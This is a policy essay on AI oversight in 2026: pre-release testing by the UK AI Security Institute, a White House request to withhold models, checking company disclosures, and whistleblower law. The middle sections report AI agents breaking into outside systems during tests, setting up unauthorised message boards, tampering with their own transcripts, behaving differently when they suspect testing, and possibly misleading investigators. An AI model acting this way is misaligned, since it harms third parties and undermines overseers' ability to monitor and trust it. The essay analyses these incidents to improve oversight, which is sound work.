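The biggest change for late system cards came from a law, California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish reports by launch day and explain changes to their frameworks. Google would now have great difficulty postponing a report by calling a public release experimental. OpenAI could still release a model like GPT-4.1 without a report if the model fell below the law's threshold for computing power, but OpenAI would no longer decide what counts as a frontier model.

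## What happened when new models were not sent to the UK institute?

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The press then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American agencies test new models before the British saw them, and later that it had dropped the request. A similar dispute in 2024 was only about whether the companies would cooperate, but by 2026 the US government also had a say in British access.

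### The reports of 2024

In 2024 Politico reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that it was "concerned" and that this, if true, would undermine the institute's mission, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release and summarise the findings. It also asked whether any developers had changed their models as a result or refused to. If a developer had denied access altogether, the government "should name them and detail their justification for doing so". Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether it had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide, but got no reply.

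The committee considered a refusal to be a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. That reading was generous to the institute, because in the published summary of the meeting the companies accepted only that testing should happen before and after release. A developer could refuse the institute access without breaking anything it had signed. A list of the developers that refused would still have been useful for identifying which were unhelpful, but not as evidence that they had broken a promise.

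Access had improved by September 2025, when Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, versions the public could not use, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers tried to get past early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences.

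### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1

By the summer of 2026 the US government had begun to decide who could use the most capable American models. After the June export controls, Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration as dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 in July, when Anthropic otherwise offered it only to selected American organisations.

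Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release.

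The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report. It said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

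Anthropic's reasons are much less clear. It limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users because the model can do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that others could misuse. That explains why it would turn away an unknown customer, but not why it would refuse a government institute whose job is to look for such misuse.

The July incident may partly explain why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5, though Ticong does not give a reason. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during UK AISI's exercise, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, and Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. The institute might therefore have been unable to run all its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 in August. But it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before OpenAI released that model on 3 September, and could presumably have run the same simulations on Mythos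 5.1.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, but that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply. The report and the official's confirmation are good evidence that the White House made a request, but its exact wording and date are not public.

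A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports this reason. The second, according to Stan, was that the developers are American and that the White House already treats each new frontier model this way.

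The security reason has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could find them in American networks, and the government would like to fix them before more people have the model. But giving a close ally's small team of testers access is a minor risk compared with a commercial launch. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If American agencies had finished testing these models before then, the companies could have given UK AISI the remaining time before launch. If the agencies had not finished, the companies were selling models that the government thought too risky to show its ally. The comparison is not exact, because testers often get a version with fewer safeguards than customers do.

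The second reason concerns which government sees a model first, and the earlier pledges partly support it. The participants at Bletchley Park tied each government's role to models developed in its own country, and the Seoul commitments mention a company's home government. But neither text gives that government a right to stop a company from showing its model to others.

The official's claim that this was already the policy for every new model is harder to assess. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release only three weeks earlier. The Americans may have tested it first, in which case the policy required the British to wait until the American review was finished. But if that review lasts until launch day, the British can't test the model before release.

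It is also less certain which models the institute did not receive because of the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the three models of 22 September, and its subtitle calls this Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The link is based on Politico's sources, and neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. Others worried about a trend among American developers that Kelly (2026) called "protectionist" in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Two weeks after both articles came out, the public learned of the White House request, which made the first fear look better founded than the second.

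### The reported reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Other outlets repeated the story in two forms. Reuters reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that American developers may now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher (2026) goes further in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writing that the administration has reinstated the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

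Even if the White House withdraws its objection, UK AISI gets a model only when the company sends it. The Reuters version is therefore safer to rely on. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it published the story, so the reversal is reported but unconfirmed.

Butcher credits the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither article includes an explanation from the White House. Reuters saw a softer stance on international safety work. It also noted that two days earlier the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

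Butcher also writes that in September the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico described a request, not an order. A September order would also have come too late to prompt the restriction, because Anthropic released the model on 1 September and the institute would have needed it in August. The White House may have made its request earlier than the press realised. On launch day Anthropic said it was coordinating access with the government, which is consistent with an earlier request but does not prove there was one.

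### The models released since

UK AISI had access to both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by 23 October, when it published results for them in its study of the July incident. Anthropic released its own analysis alongside the study, so the company and the institute were still working together. But both models had already been on the market for weeks, so the study does not show that testing before release had resumed.

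The models released in November are a better test of whether it had. The table lists the evidence for each main release from September on.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | The institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | The institute published its tests |
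| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Politico's sources; the companies had not confirmed it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Unclear | It beat the institute's hardest hacking test, but the date of access is uncertain |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Unclear | The reported reversal would have allowed it |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November | Unclear | The reported reversal would have allowed it |

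Google's case is slightly different. The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, although The Telegraph's October story also covered Google DeepMind. The company's memorandum with Britain does not guarantee access before release.

A company could settle the question with one sentence in each system card saying whether UK AISI tested the model, when the institute got access and which safeguards were on. This information would not help an attacker or a rival.

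### What the institute lost

Most importantly, UK AISI lost the chance to influence a model before anyone used it. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 system card that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its risk assessment and its decision to launch. A tester who gets the model after launch can still find a flaw, but the company then has to fix a product that people are already using.

Anthropic did have other outsiders test the model, some of them under contract to the company. Their testing may have been as good as UK AISI's would have been, but a sceptical reader would have trusted UK AISI's findings more, because a government institute does not depend on the developer for its income.

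In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, Ticong reports. UK AISI's exercises later showed a drop too, but the improvement was in doubt because the newer model suspected it was being tested. Customers would have wanted to know that on 1 September, but they learned it more than seven weeks later.

Even if the institute had been given early access, customers might not have learned of the finding by launch day. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published the results 25 days after the release. Early testing helps the company first, because it can act on what the institute tells it privately.

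The British government also lost time to prepare. Jones writes that an earlier Mythos model had led finance ministers and central bankers to hold crisis meetings about the threat to the financial system, and that Canada's finance minister called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". A government that first sees such a model at launch has to warn its banks and hospitals while attackers may already be trying it out. The danger from Mythos 5.1 was probably limited because only vetted American organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards. It would be much greater if a company sold a very capable model to the public with a weak filter that nobody in Britain had tested.

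### What it could still do

UK AISI could test Fable 5.1, the version that went on general sale the same day, without anyone's permission. Like any customer, it could look for ways past the safeguards, but it would have learned much less about the underlying model.

The institute could also keep studying models it already had. Much of its October study concerned Mythos 5, and its work on testing methods and monitoring did not require the newest release. Developers outside the United States were free to cooperate, and the institute could download any model with open weights.

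It could also have asked the Americans for their results. The American institute and UK AISI had worked closely in 2024. A summary from CAISI would have given British officials some warning, but they would have had to take its conclusions on trust, much as they would a company's. The press reports do not mention whether the White House offered a summary.

### A promise that depended on two governments

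On the public record, Anthropic does not appear to have broken any promise to Britain. Neither its memorandum with the UK nor the Seoul commitments required it to hand over a model. The company had regularly allowed early testing, but it could stop doing so without breaching a commitment.

In 2024 the MPs proposed naming developers that refused access. This could work on a company that cares about its reputation and is free to choose. Anthropic may not have felt free to choose in September 2026, because after the export controls of June it would have found it hard to treat a White House request as optional, however much it wanted to help the British.

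Public criticism of Anthropic could therefore achieve little if the obstacle was in Washington. Britain had to persuade the US government, and if The Telegraph is right, it succeeded within 17 days of Politico's story. But the two governments still disagree about how tightly to regulate AI, and the White House could make the same request again before the next release. If it did, even a British law giving the institute a right of access would leave the company facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

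When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June, it said openly that the government had asked it to. If Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, it could also have said so publicly on 1 September. Critics would then have known from the start whether to complain to the company or to the White House.

The two governments could also agree on a timetable. If American agencies had a new model for the first two weeks and UK AISI had it for the next two, a company could satisfy both before launch, and everyone would know if either had not received the model.

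## How can anyone check that a disclosure is true and complete?

A disclosure can be false, true but misleading, or incomplete. Readers can sometimes spot a contradiction from the document alone, but checking a disclosure usually requires access to the model, the company's records or its staff. Omissions are the hardest to catch because the checker has to look for something without knowing whether it exists.

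### Which check catches what

| Check | False statement | True but misleading statement | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | Good for scores | Good, if testers vary the conditions | Poor |
| Auditing records | Good | Fair | Good, if the records are complete |
| Interviewing staff | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Placing examiners inside the company | Good | Good | Good, within the agreed scope |
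| Protecting whistleblowers | Fair | Fair | Good, but unpredictable |

Repeating a test is the most direct check on a reported score. If a company reports that its filter stopped all 200 attempts to bypass it, an evaluator with the same version of the model can make another 200. One or two failures would not prove that the company lied, because a filter that fails once in 200 attempts on average has about a 37% chance of stopping all 200. Twenty failures would be very hard to explain innocently, unless the evaluator used better attacks than the company did.

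Repeating a test under different conditions can show that an accurate disclosure is misleading. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes an unreleased research model that broke into a real company's systems during a test and stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging because the model was the newest of the three involved. It later restarted the model from different points in the same run, and the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic acknowledged that the stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Readers in July could easily have mistaken an accurate account of one run for a description of the model's normal behaviour.

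Auditors can check claims that can't be settled by repeating a test, such as how many hours the testers spent. They can also find omissions if they have two records of the same events to compare. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They had the messages that the AI agents sent one another and transcripts of each agent's work. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back a large batch of transcripts, many messages would have had no matching action in the transcripts they received.

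Random samples are much less useful for finding rare events. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. To find such cases, someone has to search all the records, which in practice means having AI models read most of them.

Staff know things that the records don't show. The investigators at OpenAI interviewed nine researchers in some depth. Several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the events under investigation. One mentioned that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents, which might explain why they cooperated so readily. Interviews depend, though, on people's memories and on staff feeling free to talk.

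An examiner who works inside the company can combine all these checks and ask for more information when an answer looks odd. The examiner may also see material before the company selects what to release. But the company has to trust an outsider with its secrets, and an examiner who spends months among its staff may begin to see problems the way they do.

When managers hide something, a whistleblower may be the only source, and doesn't need the company's consent to come forward. But whistleblowers can be wrong or know only part of what happened, so someone still has to check their reports against the records.

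### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during testing. UK AISI reported a similar case from its own testing within a week of discovering it. The companies took days to months to disclose theirs.

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face contacted the FBI; OpenAI later realised its models were responsible | 21 July |
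| Three incidents with Anthropic models | April at the earliest | Anthropic searched old test runs | 30 July |
| A fourth incident with an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR | 9 September |

In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, had its own evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were behind the attack. OpenAI gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical account on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their 91-page analysis the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents had used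 the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

Anthropic's incidents might have stayed unknown without OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July. It found three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its review a week after starting it, which is fast, but the earliest incident dated from April, and the evidence had been in the company's own files all along.

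The July disclosure was also incomplete, apparently by accident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the test runs that could have reached the internet, and the agent missed some. In August, staff found the missing runs while gathering transcripts for METR, including a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no other case as serious. The outside review therefore improved the disclosure before the reviewers had drawn any conclusions, because Anthropic had to organize its records for them.

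Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The early report was still useful because it let other developers start checking their own tests, but it would have been better to publish the facts in July and leave the explanation open.

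Anthropic released a transcript of the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Researchers can now compare the company's interpretation of that run with what the model wrote and did.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express covered Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). A confirmation establishes that an incident happened, but to check a company's account of the cause, outsiders also need the transcripts or a report from someone independent who has read them.

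In a September letter to US Senate leaders, published by ARI, twenty organisations accused AI companies of not being "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", but they gave no example of a company concealing one. The incident Anthropic missed suggests that companies leave out some incidents because they search for them poorly, which a rule against lying would not fix.

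### The limits of outside evaluators

METR can examine an AI company's files only if the company invites it to, and the company decides most of the terms. METR's 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic differ a good deal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, over three visits | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
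| Staff | Investigators asked to speak with researchers and met nine | Employees may share confidential information |

The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could answer all seven correctly without giving a regulator much idea of whether the behaviour might happen again.

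OpenAI first offered the investigators two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have stopped after two days, and the investigators would have had no way to insist on more.

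The investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although that model had also taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Some agents had also tampered with their own transcripts. At least 96 showed signs of this, though all the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

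Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that using a suspect model to examine its peers would fail completely if the models were scheming together. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had let the team return for more data. The first reader is right about the worst case, but three people could not have covered this material in six days without AI help. Another developer's model would have been a better choice, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

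METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The Next Web objected in September that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company". "Funder" is a little strong, because the credits covered the analysis and not anyone's salary, but an evaluator that can't afford to do the work without the company's help is not fully independent of it.

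OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred. The published version opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. Other evaluators should include a similar statement, because it gives readers an outsider's word on whether the missing material mattered.

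Evaluators may also hold back without being asked. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their praise of OpenAI for being "very forthcoming" may be entirely deserved, but METR's hope of being invited again could also have influenced it.

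Other evaluators, including UK AISI and Apollo Research, have worked under similar limits, such as having only days with a new model. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

Experts with a legal role don't depend on companies to invite them back. According to The Next Web, the EU set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. If the panel warns that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU, the Commission can use its investigative powers. But the experts must first learn of the risk, and they may have little information about a model that has never left the company.

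### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports on 2 October that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three then posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded publicly on 9 October.

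Chan (2026) reports both accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had done.

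Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

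Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher's job may include talking to an evaluator while a company policy limits what he can pass on, and Korbak could have crossed that limit without meaning to. OpenAI could also have enforced a vague policy more strictly because it disliked what the three were saying. To settle this, someone would have to compare what each of them disclosed with what each was allowed to disclose at the time. A reviewer whom both sides trusted could do that in confidence and publish only the conclusion.

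Until then, the dismissals may make staff more cautious with evaluators, even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who doesn't know exactly why OpenAI fired Korbak has good reason to answer METR's questions as narrowly as possible. Such answers would make interviews less useful, and interviews gave METR some of its best evidence about events outside its agreed period. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces the problem by giving employees permission to share confidential information. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company, but those monitors will also need staff who are willing to talk.

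### What protects a whistleblower

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the California law explicitly protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Other employees can most likely use the channel too, but only to report that the company has broken the law.

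The three OpenAI researchers might well count as covered employees, but SB 53 protects only reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who gave METR evidence of a catastrophic risk without permission could not rely on this part of the law. It also doesn't fit Korbak's case well, since he describes his contact with METR as ordinary work.

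The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified and what they could report, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. For example, Anthropic's first three incidents happened in test environments run with an outside firm, Irregular. If one of Irregular's employees had spotted them first, the law would probably not have protected that person for reporting them.

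Ganz and Koch are more hopeful in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. They cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. If AI companies respond the same way, the law could work partly by getting them to fix problems before anyone has to go to the government, and this benefit would hardly show up in the number of official reports.

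### Checking compliance in California

SB 53 requires companies to describe their safety practices and report their test results, but nobody has to verify what they disclose. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further, calling what the law provides merely "disclosure of intentions". That phrase understates the law, which also requires test results, but the analysis is right that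 verification is missing.

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues want government bodies to check what companies disclose under SB 53, following the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out for the state. They also recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide early which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by importance.

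Checking disclosures takes money and staff time, and METR's work at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much a serious check requires. Three investigators spent six days on site and used about $400,000 of computing to answer seven questions about a single incident. The computing alone equals 40% of the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Two dozen such investigations would use nearly $10 million of computing, not counting the investigators' pay.

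More detailed frameworks would give auditors more specific commitments to check, but companies would have to revise them more often as their methods changed. Wider incident reporting would produce more early warnings but also more false alarms, and California's Office of Emergency Services would need staff who could tell them apart. If the rules covered more companies, those staff would have less time for each one.

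The money is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model, so a shortage of skilled people is probably the bigger constraint. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and the companies are competing for the same people. For example, since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a conflict of interest even if the developer pays none of the audit's costs.

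California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, one on how independent organisations can verify AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. On 18 November, the governor announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An auditor present during training could examine models that a company never plans to release, such as the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

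## Would binding duties work better than voluntary ones?

So far, binding duties have been better at getting a minimum of information from every company, while voluntary arrangements have given government testers earlier and closer access to models. A country can have both if the law sets the minimum and companies can still choose to give a research institute more. Most current British and American proposals would allow this, but they differ on how far a government could act on what it learned.

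### The case for voluntary arrangements

AI changes faster than legislation. In November 2026, UK AISI told the Prime Minister that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). At that rate, the tasks grow more than twelvefold in 18 months, so a test that legislators wrote into a bill today could be far too easy by the time any company had to take it. An institute that works by agreement can change its tests at any time. UK AISI ran a new one on GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the July break-ins that inspired it.

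Engineers can also speak more freely to a body that cannot fine their employer. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new model behaves differently when its prompt suggests that nobody is monitoring it, but she has only two odd transcripts as evidence. She could mention this to a UK AISI tester, who could look into it that week. If the tester worked for a regulator, her company's lawyers would probably want to check first whether the suspicion was evidence of a breach.

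Legislators also have to define what a company must hand over, and a company that resents the law will hand over only what it requires. OpenAI let UK AISI read Astra's full reasoning and run the model without its hacking filters, but a law drafted in 2023 would probably not have mentioned either kind of access.

UK AISI has built its reputation this way. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton writes that it has become developers' "trusted partner" for testing dangerous capabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing talented engineers into government for less than companies pay, and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies.

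### The case for law

A company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause and release Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI because no law required it to do otherwise.

Voluntary arrangements also favour companies that don't join, because they avoid the delay for testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company set out to create a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety, but that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. His later proposals suggest that a company will do much less alone than under a common rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He wants the law to make every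 company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

An institute without legal powers may also find a danger and be unable to act on it. In a Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that UK AISI's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her criticism is a little unfair, because the institute concentrates on security risks and may never have tested for such images. But even if it had found the fault, xAI could still have released the model.

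The British government has preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. The minister Kanishka Narayan explained this in January 2026, in a written answer to a question about how the government could delay a model that might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach suits a chatbot that gives patients bad advice, because a health regulator can step in, but it would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI's own tests.

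The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government that answers to Parliament. Under a voluntary system, company managers make those decisions for the public, even if every company keeps its promises.

### Which case fits the record better

Voluntary commitments have less of a speed advantage over binding duties than they seem to. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Voluntary commitments work quickly when companies are willing, but other companies can delay indefinitely. Mistral and Z.ai missed their voluntary deadline for a safety framework by more than a year.

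The two approaches can be compared directly on access to Claude Mythos. UK AISI had evaluated the model by the end of April 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The European Commission, whose enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, asked for access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. That month, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

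By the autumn the positions had changed. UK AISI had not been given access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, while the AI Office was demanding more documents about the summer's break-ins than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. Every signatory of the EU code must also give the AI Office a model report, which no published British agreement provides for. But there is no public sign yet that the Office has tested a model as closely as UK AISI tested Astra.

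This doesn't prove that legal powers make companies less open. UK AISI had nearly three years' head start and has a much larger technical team, and by early December the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

American experience also casts doubt on the idea that companies trust an institute because their government cannot punish them. The Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. In the following months Anthropic still told CAISI and the NSA about unpublished findings on encryption, though fear may have contributed to that openness.

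A country can also keep the testers separate from the officials who impose penalties. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has asked for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain.

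The difficulty is deciding what the testers should tell the regulator. If UK AISI passed on everything, companies would treat the two as one body, and if it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests. One solution is to require the institute to report only severe dangers and to tell companies in advance what counts as severe. A researcher with two odd transcripts could then still discuss them with the testers.

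### The British proposals

The Commons committee published its report on 18 November 2026. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. Four of the gaps concern disclosure:

- UK AISI has no statutory power to obtain a model;
- nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims;
- companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release;
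- companies do not have to report incidents.

Suppose an AI company claims that its new model could not help an amateur break into a water utility's network. If Parliament closed all four gaps, the company would have to produce its evidence before release, an outsider would check it, and officials could obtain the model and attack it themselves. If a break-in happened anyway, the AI company would have to report it.

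Whether anyone could act on this information depends largely on closing the remaining gaps. These include no definition of acceptable risk, weak controls on models in training or internal use, and no power to halt a release. An official who had all the evidence but no agreed threshold would struggle to justify calling a model too dangerous.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. A company under such a duty could not defend itself by saying that no rule mentioned the particular danger. But the company would also have more trouble knowing in advance whether it had done enough, which is a reason to combine the duty with specific rules, as the committee suggests.

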